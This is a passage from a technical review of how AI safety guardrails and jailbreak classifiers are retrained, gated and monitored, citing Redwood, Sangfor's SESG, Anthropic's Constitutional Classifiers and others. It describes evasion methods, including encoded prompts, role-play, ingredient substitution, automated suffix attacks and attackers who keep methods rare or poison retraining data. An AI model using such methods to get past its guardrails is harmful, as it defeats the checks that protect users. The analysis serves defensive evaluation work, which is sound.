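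The second test used hate speech that people had written to defeat classifiers. The updated classifier caught 85% of it, up from 71%. The false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so both versions blocked most of the harmless comments. Blocking a random fifth of the comments that the old version passed would have added about as many false positives and raised the share of hate speech caught to about 77%.

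Some of the remaining gain may also come from the change in threshold. Xin and colleagues set the old version's threshold on old data and the updated version's on new data. They don't report how the old version would have done with a threshold set on the new data. Resetting the threshold is the easiest alternative to retraining, so it is worth trying first.

Their claim that targeted examples work better than random ones is also hard to assess. In both tests, they report that the classifier trained on random examples caught a smaller share of the toxic comments than the one trained on targeted examples, but that the toxic comments it missed made up a smaller share of all comments. These results can't both be true if the two classifiers were tested on the same comments, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from different data.

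To measure missed toxic comments, DriftGuard also needs correct labels for new comments, which Xin and colleagues had because they worked with finished datasets.

### A release gate and its blind spots

A release gate is a fixed set of tests and thresholds that a retrained version must pass before it replaces the old one. SESG's gate uses the new version's F1 on the new threat and its largest drop in F1 from the deployed version's score on any earlier threat.

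| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat below 90 | Generate new training data |
| F1 of at least 95, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Correct the model with reinforcement learning |

In the corrective stage, the guardrail answers each training prompt eight times and is rewarded for correct verdicts. Training penalises missed harm more heavily than over-blocking and concentrates on prompts the guardrail still gets wrong. The stage adds about eight hours to a round that otherwise takes sixteen. Two of the six rounds needed it, and in the role-play round it raised F1 from 93.46 to 98.44. The next round discards the corrected weights and starts from the base model, so it has to pass the gate without them.

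Fixing the thresholds in advance stops anyone from lowering them because a customer is waiting. But a version can reach the required F1 and over-block. On the gambling test set, a version that caught every harmful request could block 37 of the 399 harmless ones, or 9%, and still reach an F1 of 95. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 56 harmless prompts, and a version could block 13 of them, or 23%, and still pass.

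The limit on falling scores has a similar weakness, because SESG compares each version only with the one before. The score on an earlier threat could drop from 99 to 95, then 91, then 87, without breaking the rule. Nothing like this happened in the six published rounds, but a loop that runs every two weeks for years gives it many more chances to happen.

The release rule doesn't test the guardrail on ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues track six public benchmarks to check its general ability, but the results don't affect the decision to deploy. F1 on one of them fell by four points in the gambling round. The harmless prompts used in the rule are mostly close to the threats in topic or style, so a version that started blocking 2% of routine questions about bank transfers could pass, even though its users would notice within hours.

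The gate set also appears to be the test set. Ming and colleagues describe no separate data for the release decision, and the scores they give when explaining the corrective stage match those in their main results. If so, the fact that every released version scored above 95 on its own threat isn't independent evidence of performance, because SESG only releases versions that do. A version whose true score is 94 can pass by luck, and each retry gives it another chance. With so few retries, the published scores are probably only slightly too high. Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on three sets of attacks reproduced from other researchers' work. These are a better check on missed harm, but they contain no harmless prompts, so they can't reveal over-blocking.

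A stricter release gate would be easy to build. It would set separate limits on missed harm and over-blocking, compare the new version's score on each earlier threat with the best score any version had achieved on it, and include several thousand items of ordinary traffic. The team would keep another test set for its published results and never use it to choose between versions. The engineers should also replace part of the gate set from time to time, because it becomes less reliable as they gradually adapt their methods to it.

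### Correcting verdicts without retraining

Every retrained version needs these checks and may introduce new errors. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, therefore leave the classifier unchanged and correct its verdicts afterwards. Their method assumes that a classifier built from a large language model represents more about a text than its verdict shows, and that this may include the information needed to recognise a mistake.

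They extract it with probes, which are very simple models that read the classifier's internal state. When the classifier judges a prompt and response, it produces a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, z, depending on the model. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the verdict is correct:

P(correct) = σ(w_y · z + b_y)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a calibration step then adjusts the result to match observed error rates. If the estimated probability is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict. The subscript y indicates separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. A wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict over-blocks, so the two kinds of error may leave different traces in z. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the intended policy more often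 than a single shared probe did.

Sandoval and Topcu tried this with three public classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with a written safety policy rose in all six combinations, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. Over-blocking fell in three cases and rose in three, with the largest rise, from 1.8% to 8.8%, for a classifier called Beaver. As with DriftGuard, part of the improvement in caught harm therefore came from accepting more false positives.

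A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the policy labels, and the probes learned to imitate its judgements, including any mistakes. When the researchers scored the results against human labels instead, four combinations improved and two got worse. The classifier WildGuard declined the most, from 98.7% agreement with the human labels to 95.7% after correction. It had an advantage on those labels because they came from its training dataset. Still, a team with a well-suited classifier could make it worse by correcting it with a less reliable judge.

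The same probes also provide a drift alarm that needs no labels. The system tracks how often the probes flag a verdict as doubtful and raises an alarm if that rate stays above the rate in 2,000 earlier items for long enough. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by adding items from one harm category, such as fraud or defamation, to a stream of ordinary traffic. The probes had never trained on that category, and its share of the stream rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

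The alarm went off in all 100 runs (ten categories, ten runs each), typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category had arrived. The system gave false alarms in 14 of 90 streams with no added category. A simpler monitor, which applied a standard statistical test to the classifier's confidence scores, detected the new category in all 100 runs slightly later, at about 13.4% of traffic, and gave no false alarms. The probes are therefore needed for the repair but not for the alarm.

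After an alarm, the team labels 300 recent items and retrains the probes. It then tests them on 300 other labelled items. The new probes pass if, compared with before the drift, the share of harm caught is at most 5 points lower and over-blocking is at most 5 points higher. If they fail, the team can label more items, up to four batches in total. In the simulation, 79 of the 100 episodes ended with probes that passed, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels. Without the limit on labels, 87 episodes did.

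Many of the 79 episodes counted as repaired probably needed no repair, because the drift had done too little damage. The new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of them, the same amount in 27, and slightly less in 8. In the last two groups, 35 episodes in total, the old probes would also have met the standard for catching harm, since they caught at least as much as the new probes, which passed. Over-blocking changed very little in any of the 79, so the old probes would probably have passed overall in most of these 35 episodes.

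The researchers fine-tune the classifier only for episodes that the probes can't fix, and they tried it on one. The fine-tuned classifier caught more harm, but in four of five training runs it blocked too much harmless content until they added new probes. The original classifier with new probes passed on a larger test set, so this episode may not have needed fine-tuning.

Repeated repairs revealed a more serious problem. After each successful repair, the system treats the new mixture of traffic as normal. In five sequences of consecutive campaigns, it completed four, three, three, two and zero repairs before stopping. Two sequences ended because a new campaign raised no alarm. By then, attack material made up 42% of the traffic treated as normal in one sequence and 54% in the other, so one more category hardly changed the counts.

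All this evidence on drift comes from one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, and one English dataset of single exchanges. The categories were new to the probes but not necessarily to the classifier, and the simulated attackers didn't respond to the defence. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state. A company that rents a classifier through an online service may get only a confidence score, and probes that used this alone caught far less of the missed harm (22% instead of 70% for Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset).

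A probe can only use information that the classifier already represents, so if the classifier represents a language or a cipher too poorly to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the team will have to retrain it. For more familiar kinds of harm, probes could be a temporary fix. The team can train them on an ordinary processor once it has a few hundred labels, and remove them without changing the classifier. That would give the team time to prepare a retraining round and test the result.

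## Measured gains against repeated, altered and new attacks

After an update, a guardrail may face a repeated attack (one it was trained on, but with a different harmful request), an altered version of that attack, or a new kind of attack. Published gains are large for repeated attacks, smaller for altered ones and slight for new ones. They also depend on whether attackers can test attacks against the updated version, which few experiments allow, though one early study did.

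### People attacking the retrained version

For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a project at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter stories. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if anyone in it got hurt. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic mistakes a more powerful system might make.

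The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts. They then paid contractors to write excerpts that described injuries but that the classifier would accept, and retrained it on the results. The new data included 1,492 failures that contractors wrote unaided, 12,514 paraphrases of such failures by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. For every example they added, the researchers removed an ordinary excerpt, so the first and retrained classifiers had the same amount of training data.

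Contractors then attacked both classifiers. These are the average times they needed to find a failure:

| | First classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier by hand, from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is a loose estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes. The tool offset most of that increase, and attackers who used it broke the retrained classifier in 26 minutes.

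Retraining did not increase over-blocking, which was already high. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the first classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences and the retrained one 24.5%. That rate is tolerable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a chatbot guardrail that rejected a quarter of harmless questions would be useless. The improvement could not be seen on ordinary text, where the classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

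The retrained classifier resisted most of the attacks that contractors had written for earlier versions, and attacks written for it usually worked on the earlier versions too. Retraining therefore seems to have removed old errors without adding many new ones. The remaining failures were also milder, and many only implied an injury. One researcher rated ten failures per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found the retrained classifier's failures less severe, though the sample was small. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still get descriptions of direct injuries past their classifiers.

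When the team announced these results online, a commenter objected that a doubling is small. The commenter had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude, enough to stop an unaided person from finding any failure, and guessed that the first doubling is the easiest. One of the researchers agreed that they had hoped for more, and pointed out that 4,900 tool-assisted examples are few and that the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters. The team later added a note that the announcement's tone had been too positive for its "somewhat weak results". In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) recalls that the original aim was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

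The objection is fair. By the team's estimate, a contractor with the tool cost about $8 per failure before retraining, so the cost rose to perhaps $16, which would deter almost no serious attacker. The study is still a better measurement than most that followed, because people could adapt their attacks to the retrained classifier. Later studies mostly test a new version on attacks prepared without access to it.

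### The same attack with a different request

Peng and colleagues tested six attack strategies on three chatbots, each behind a public guardrail, Llama Guard 2. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the guardrail and obtain a harmful response. After they trained the guardrail on variants of one example per strategy, the success rate on new requests fell by a factor of more than 240.

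The exact factor is uncertain because it depends on a small number of successful attacks. With 100 test requests per strategy, there were about 1,700 attempts across the three chatbots. Even if all of them had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes. Two or three more would change the factor considerably, though the reduction would still be very large.

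Over-blocking hardly rose, though Peng and colleagues caution that this is partly because the guardrail was trained on queries from WildChat, the same collection used to test it for over-blocking. The overlap may also have made the attack results look better, because the researchers set the guardrail's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its earlier level. A guardrail that easily recognises WildChat queries can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them. That threshold stops more attacks but may also block harmless queries from people who write differently.

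In the ten-month test by Piet and colleagues, a detector trained only on the first month caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while one retrained weekly caught 99.7%, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the last month, the fixed detector's catch rate had dropped to 94.5%, while the retrained one still caught 99.7%. If about nine tenths of the 3,900 jailbreaks came after the first month, the fixed detector missed about 150 and the retrained one about 10, and each blocked fewer than 20 harmless prompts.

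Most of this tests repeats, since each of the 76 texts behind the simulated jailbreaks appeared about 40 times on average. Self-labels worked as well as human ones for the main detector, which has three billion parameters, but not for a model about a third of its size. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smaller model caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with human ones. When the researchers kept the larger model's weights fixed and trained only a final layer, self-labelling lowered the catch rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. They ran each variant only once, but a team with a small or mostly frozen guardrail should probably not rely on self-labels.

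Yang and colleagues compared how quickly AdaptiveGuard and LlamaGuard, Meta's public guardrail, learn to catch an attack, testing both on 50 new prompts of each type. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best result (range 2 to 38), and LlamaGuard needed 4 (range 4 to 44). A preliminary test showed the need for such updates. An 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard caught 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 after the researchers encoded the same prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

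The comparison of 2 steps with 4 is weak evidence of robustness, however, because it counts the steps each guardrail took to reach its own best result. On prompts in Base64 or Zulu, both guardrails often levelled off below their best results on simpler attacks. AdaptiveGuard also had an advantage, because its original training had included about 17,000 jailbreak prompts to teach it what unusual input looks like. In practice, the difference between 2 and 4 steps is a matter of seconds.

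The effect on false positives is even less clear. The attack tests contain only harmful prompts, so the only evidence is the F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. If the harmful prompts count as the positives, a guardrail could get that score by catching 74% of them and blocking nothing harmless, or by catching all of them and blocking 71% of the harmless prompts.

Ming and colleagues report results for the six rounds in which SESG updated Sangfor's guardrail between April and June 2026. The table gives the guardrail's F1 score on each new threat. The column "before its round" gives the score of the last version that had not trained on that threat.

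| Threat, in order of training | First version | Before its round | After its round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
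| Requests in mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

Performance against every threat improved sharply in the round that targeted it, and later rounds hardly changed that performance. Over-blocking also fell for gambling and role-play, the only two threats for which Ming and colleagues report it. Scores on six general benchmarks showed little change between the first and last versions, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.0.

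A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Ming and colleagues describe this as roughly a fifth of the time, but their ranges give 18% to 60%, so a fifth is near the favourable end. The number of threats handled rose less, from three or four a month by the staff to about seven a month with SESG, which closed 14 of 15 in two months.

This is a vendor's account of its own product. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. "Closed" means a new version passed the company's release rule on its own test set, which doesn't show that attacks on customers stopped working. The team also chose which six of the 15 threats to publish. It compared its guardrail with eight public ones that had received no updates for those threats, so the gains over Sangfor's earlier versions are more informative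 than the lead over the public guardrails. Those gains are so large that a favourable choice of test set could hardly explain all of them, but nobody outside the company has measured them in live traffic.

### Altered forms of a known attack

Attackers rarely reuse a blocked method unchanged, so for each strategy, Peng and colleagues prepared a variant that the guardrail had not trained on. Some variants used Morse code instead of numerical character codes or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Others hid a request in a paragraph instead of a table or computer script. Attacks that had escalated over several plain-English messages now also encoded each message.

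On these variants, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. That is still a big improvement, but it leaves an attacker a much better chance than a 240-fold reduction does. If 40% of attempts succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave one success in 600 attempts, whereas a 15-fold reduction would leave one in about 37. At that rate, a script that tries a few dozen variations would have a good chance of getting through.

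How a guardrail is updated after an attack affects how well it blocks variants of that attack. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching patterns to block the observed attacks. With one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of repeated attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the fine-tuned guardrail did. A pattern can match a telltale phrase, but attackers can easily change the phrase. Fine-tuning can pick up on less superficial features, though it isn't guaranteed to.

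Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's guardrail on three published attacks that use the same techniques as the jailbreaks in their table but were not in the guardrail's training data. These test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the share the guardrail missed can be calculated from the F1 scores. In the round that covered each technique, that share fell from 40% to 11% for classical Chinese, from 20% to 4% for role-play, and from 37% to 14% for mathematical symbols. These 2.6- to 5-fold reductions are not directly comparable with the results of Peng and colleagues, who also count an attack as a failure when the chatbot itself refuses, but they suggest that a 15-fold gain on variants is not typical.

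Some of this improvement also only brought Sangfor's guardrail close to the level of an existing public one. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which is about a third the size of Sangfor's, scored 97.78 on the published role-play attack and 90.23 on the mathematical one without any of these updates. Sangfor's latest version scored 97.08 and 92.36. The role-play attack dates from 2023, so Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on similar prompts. Qwen3Guard may also block more prompts in general, which a test without harmless prompts can't detect. It scored only 80.47 on Sangfor's own role-play test, which includes harmless prompts. The updates did give Sangfor's guardrail a real lead on classical Chinese, where Qwen3Guard scored 56.32 on the published attack.

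### New kinds of attack

Piet and colleagues' detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their ten months of prompts, but few of the attacks generated by software. All the jailbreaks in its training data were human-written. The researchers tested it on the output of GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text to add to a harmful request. They made 1,200 prompts with GCG and 1,600 with AutoDAN, and about three quarters of each set produced a harmful response from the chatbot they used. The detector caught 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN attacks.

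Their active monitoring, which tests what a suspected jailbreak does to a chatbot, caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks. Most of its misses came from the step that separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, which has trouble with partly nonsensical prompts. Active monitoring doesn't rely on training data, so it can catch attacks unlike those the detector was trained on, and retraining on what it finds might teach the detector about such attacks. In the researchers' ten months of data, the combination raised the share of jailbreaks caught only from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, but the data contained few new kinds of attack to find. The researchers did not try retraining the detector on GCG or AutoDAN.

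Sangfor's results allow a more gradual comparison because Ming and colleagues scored every version on threats it had not yet trained on. The guardrail's score for mathematical symbols rose from 57.95 to 68.67 over five rounds of training on other threats. Its gambling score rose 7.6 points in the same way, and its role-play score rose 3.2. Training on one threat seems to help a little with others, perhaps because each round also improves the guardrail's detection of intent instead of surface form. But the gain from training on the threat itself was at least three times as large in nearly every case. For false territorial claims, the score rose 74 points from direct training and 3 from training on other threats. These results give little reason to expect that the loop will prepare a guardrail for unknown threats.

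Gains also carried over between related attack methods in Redwood's story filter. Contractors using the software tool already took longer to break versions of the filter trained only on hand-written failures and their paraphrases. But those attacks all had the same target, a sentence about an injury, and the same kind of person wrote them.

### When new examples are not enough

Some failures persist because the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs to avoid them. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, encountered this with the classifiers it described in early 2025. One checked what the user wrote and another what the chatbot wrote. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's researchers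 say they can adapt rapidly by updating the rules and generating new training data.

The weakness was that each classifier received only half of the exchange. Suppose an attacker asks for instructions for making a poison and tells the chatbot to replace the name of every ingredient with that of a food. The output looks like a recipe, and a request for a real recipe might produce exactly the same text. An output classifier has to classify both the same way. If the team labels the disguised text as harmful and retrains the classifier, it can only learn to block recipes.

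In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the chatbot's output together with the input that led to it. Human attackers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk weaknesses per attempt than with the researchers' own implementation of the older design. This gain is about as large as Redwood's, though the two studies measure different things. Anthropic's gain came at least partly from changing what the classifier reads.

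The new classifier needed more computing power, so the researchers put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final system, simple probes similar to those Sandoval and Topcu used to correct verdicts read Claude's internal state during every exchange and pass only suspicious exchanges to the more powerful classifier. This reduced the additional computation more than 40-fold compared with running the new classifier on every exchange. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic puts the remaining additional computation at about 1% and describes the refusal rate as much lower than with the older system, which had made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions.

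Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent more than 1,700 hours on the tests. None of them found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that consistently obtains highly detailed answers to all of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that worked for only some of the questions would not count. Even if all 1,700 hours had gone into the final system, finding none would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours, and a determined group could spend that long. The company was also testing its own product, as Sangfor was.

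Still, the episode suggests a useful check before any retraining round. The team can show a person the failure cases with only the information the classifier gets. If that person can't tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones either, more examples will mostly teach the classifier to over-block, and the team should change what information the classifier gets instead.

### Attackers who adapt

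Most of these gains, including those of Piet and colleagues, come from tests in which the attacker does not respond to the update. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, without looking for weaknesses in the retrained guardrail, and they warn that people who know how it learns may be able to design attacks that evade it. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to individual published defences for language models and bypassed most of the defences, including some that had seemed nearly unbreakable in their developers' own tests.

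An attacker who knows that a guardrail trains on generated variants of observed attacks could, for example, keep an effective method secret and use it rarely to keep it out of the training data. Or the attacker could run many low-effort attacks that resemble a popular kind of harmless request, hoping the team will retrain the guardrail to block both. Neither tactic requires access to the guardrail's weights.

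A loop's speed may then matter more than the robustness of any one version. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 1,000 times a day and it succeeds 40% of the time. About 270 attempts succeed during a 16-hour update, compared with about 1,080 during a 65-hour one. But Sangfor's 16 hours don't include the time needed to notice the attack. If that takes two weeks, another 5,600 attempts succeed first, and the faster update reduces total successes by only about 12%. Peng and colleagues stress early discovery and suggest paying people who report new jailbreaks.

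They also point out that rapid updates work best when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs many exchanges to cause harm, because the team then has time to correct the guardrail. If a single response can cause serious harm, an update the next day is too late, even if it blocks every later attempt.

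## Why repeating the same retraining can give a different classifier

Most measurements of the gains so far use one training run per version. If the same team repeated a round with the same threat, code and budget, it would get a somewhat different classifier, which might miss more harm or fail the release tests. Part of any reported gain may therefore be luck, and estimating how much takes several runs.

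### Three aims of reproducibility

The strictest aim is to get identical weights by rerunning the same code on the same data. In an audit, this lets an investigator check whether a certain batch of data produced the guardrail that was running on a certain day, by retraining it and comparing the files. But identical weights don't show that the method works, because a team can also reproduce a lucky result exactly.

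A looser aim is to repeat the procedure with new random choices and get a classifier that behaves equivalently. The weights will differ, so the team has to decide beforehand what counts as equivalent, for example a miss rate within two percentage points and the same verdict on 98% of ordinary traffic. A company that depends on regular updates mainly needs this kind of reproducibility.

Researchers also want to confirm a finding with other data, models or research teams. Ming and colleagues ran SESG's six rounds on three other base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On each of the six new threats, the final F1 scores of these models and Sangfor's own model were within 1.6 points of each other, and all were above 95. SESG's release rule narrows that range because it requires a score of at least 95 on each new threat. The result shows that the gains don't depend on one base model, but since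 the threats and test sets came from the same company, it doesn't show that another company would get the same gains.

### Generated examples and their labels

Two runs of the same round can differ before training begins. A generator chooses each word partly at random, so a second run of SESG would expand the same 30 observed attacks into a different 4,000 examples. Engineers can set the generator's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. The generator then always chooses the most probable word, but its output can still change from run to run.

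The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers in many random orders.

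These differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model picks when two words are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word changes, everything the model writes after it can change too.

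Yuan and colleagues tested four language models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the usual 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these setups. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy was the same on all 12. That test had only 30 problems, and on a set of 500 the standard deviation was about 1 point. Reasoning models are especially affected because they write thousands of words before answering.

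A rented model's output can vary even if its hardware never changes. Thinking Machines Lab explains that a server combines different users' requests into batches, and that batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. A generator's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab disputes Yuan and colleagues' explanation that the order depends on which parallel calculation finishes first, pointing out that a language model gives the same result every time it processes exactly the same batch. Yuan and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this, since they changed the batch size and the hardware.

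The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three types of graphics processor, though only for one kind of layer. Both methods are for teams that run their own models. SESG's users can't apply them to GPT-5, one of its three generators, because OpenAI's customers can't control how its servers add numbers.

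Language model judges vary for the same reasons. Sandoval and Topcu asked for a temperature of zero when they used GPT-5-Nano to label about 28,000 items, but that model always runs at a temperature of 1. They therefore saved the labels and reused them in every experiment. This makes their experiments repeatable but hides the variation in labeling, because they don't report how many labels a second pass would have changed.

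A guardrail that gives its verdict in its first word is less affected by rounding than a model that writes long texts. Rounding can flip the verdict only if the prompt's score is almost exactly at the threshold.

SESG introduces more randomness when it uses the deployed guardrail to sort training examples into hard and easy. An example that the guardrail gets right 95% of the time counts as hard in about 34% of runs, so two runs would put it in different groups about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66).

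### Random choices during training

Training involves random choices even when the data is identical. The program shuffles the examples, may start from random weights, and often crops or distorts images at random. A seed is a number that fixes such choices, so reusing the seeds repeats them.

Fixing only some of the random seeds does little to make retraining repeatable. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained image classifiers thousands of times, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the image distortions, together or separately. In full-length training, varying just one of the three produced as much variation in accuracy as varying all of them. In short training runs, slightly changing a single starting weight changed 7.0% to 7.5% of the predictions. Summers and Dinneen also found in *Nondeterminism and Instability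 in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that all sources of randomness have similar effects. They attribute this to unstable training, in which a small early difference grows whatever its cause.

Graphics processors add randomness that seeds don't control. One common calculation in training runs faster if the processor adds partial results as they finish, so the order of addition can vary between runs and change how the total is rounded. A language model can answer prompts without this variation. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this kind of randomness separately from that of seeds. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 ten times under each condition. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.17 points when everything could vary and 0.13 when they fixed the seeds but not the arithmetic.

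Both figures are small, but Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more for individual classes and for small groups of people. In one test on photographs of faces, men with the attribute the network had to detect made up only 0.8% of the images, and results varied more from run to run for men than for women. Newly discovered failure cases are also a small part of a guardrail's training data, so performance on them, which retraining is supposed to improve, may be among the least stable.

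A team can remove this randomness too, but training can then take much longer. In the worst case that Zhuang and colleagues measured, fully repeatable training added 746% to the running time, which would turn a six-hour run into one of about 51 hours. That was for an image network on an older processor, and the slowdown varied greatly between networks and processors. A team might accept it for the few versions that an auditor needs to rebuild, but not for every experiment.

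The last source of variation is the threshold. If a team sets it so that the guardrail blocks 5 of 500 harmless prompts, or 1%, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2% (a 95% range). With 100 blocked out of 10,000, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. Two teams with identical weights could therefore choose different thresholds and release guardrails that behave differently.

### One fine-tune with five seeds

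Sandoval and Topcu treat fine-tuning as a last resort and tested it in one drift episode, on the guardrail Llama-Guard-3. They repeated the training with five random seeds on the same 480 labelled items. Recall, the share of harmful items caught, rose by 6.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across seeds.

To pass, a version had to reach a recall of at least 76.05% and block at most 6.92% of harmless items. The researchers tested all five versions on a set of 2,820 items and on a 300-item release gate. They also tested the versions with refitted probes, the simple models that correct the guardrail's verdicts.

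| | Recall, large set | Over-blocking, large set | Passed on large set | Passed at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Fine-tuned, with refitted probe | 79.2% on average | 3.3% on average | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A team that trained only once could have reported a recall gain of about 4 points or almost 9, depending on the seed. It would probably also have released a guardrail that blocked too much, since four of the five versions passed the gate but four of the five exceeded the over-blocking limit on the large set.

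The refitted probes solved the over-blocking problem and reduced the standard deviation in recall from 1.9 points to 0.4. They also removed most of the gain from fine-tuning. With a refitted probe, the original guardrail had a recall of 78.4% on the large set, and fine-tuning raised that by less than a point. Resetting the threshold separately for each seed might also have brought over-blocking under the limit, while lowering recall somewhat.

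### Passing a small gate by chance

The gate gave different answers from the large set because it contained only 47 harmful items. If p is a version's true recall and n is the number of harmful items, the standard error of the measured recall is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For p = 0.792 and n = 47, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points. Sandoval and Topcu estimate it at 3 to 7 points across their drift episodes, which is about as large as the improvements the gate is supposed to detect.

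A version must catch at least 36 of the 47 harmful items to meet the 76.05% recall limit, because 35 is only 74.5%. A version with a true recall of 79.2%, three points above the limit, fails about 26% of the time. A version with a true recall of 74%, which should fail, passes about 42% of the time. The over-blocking limit is no more reliable with a test set this size. A version that really blocks 7.5% of harmless items would meet it more than a third of the time.

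In the experiment, one of the five versions with refitted probes failed the gate because it caught one harmful item too few. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 410 harmful items, or roughly 2,600 labels with the same mix of harmful and harmless items, compared with the 300 labels the loop sets aside for its gate.

Sandoval and Topcu's other results show how often such luck changes an outcome. They repaired the same 100 drift episodes twice, once with a limit on the number of labels and once without, and drew different labelled items each time. Five episodes that failed with the limit passed without it, even though they used no more labels than the limit allowed. Three that passed with the limit never passed without it. At least eight of the 100 outcomes therefore depended on which items the researchers drew.

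### Churn and negative flips

Two versions of a classifier can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree about many inputs. Churn measures this disagreement. For two versions h₁ and h₂ and n test inputs, it is

churn = (1/n) × Σ 1[h₁(xᵢ) ≠ h₂(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the formula gives the share of inputs on which the versions differ. Zhuang and colleagues take this definition from a 2016 paper by Milani Fard and colleagues.

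Churn doesn't distinguish corrected mistakes from new ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. If yᵢ is the correct label,

negative flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[h_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and h_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
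|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93% | 2% | 95% |
| Old version wrong | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

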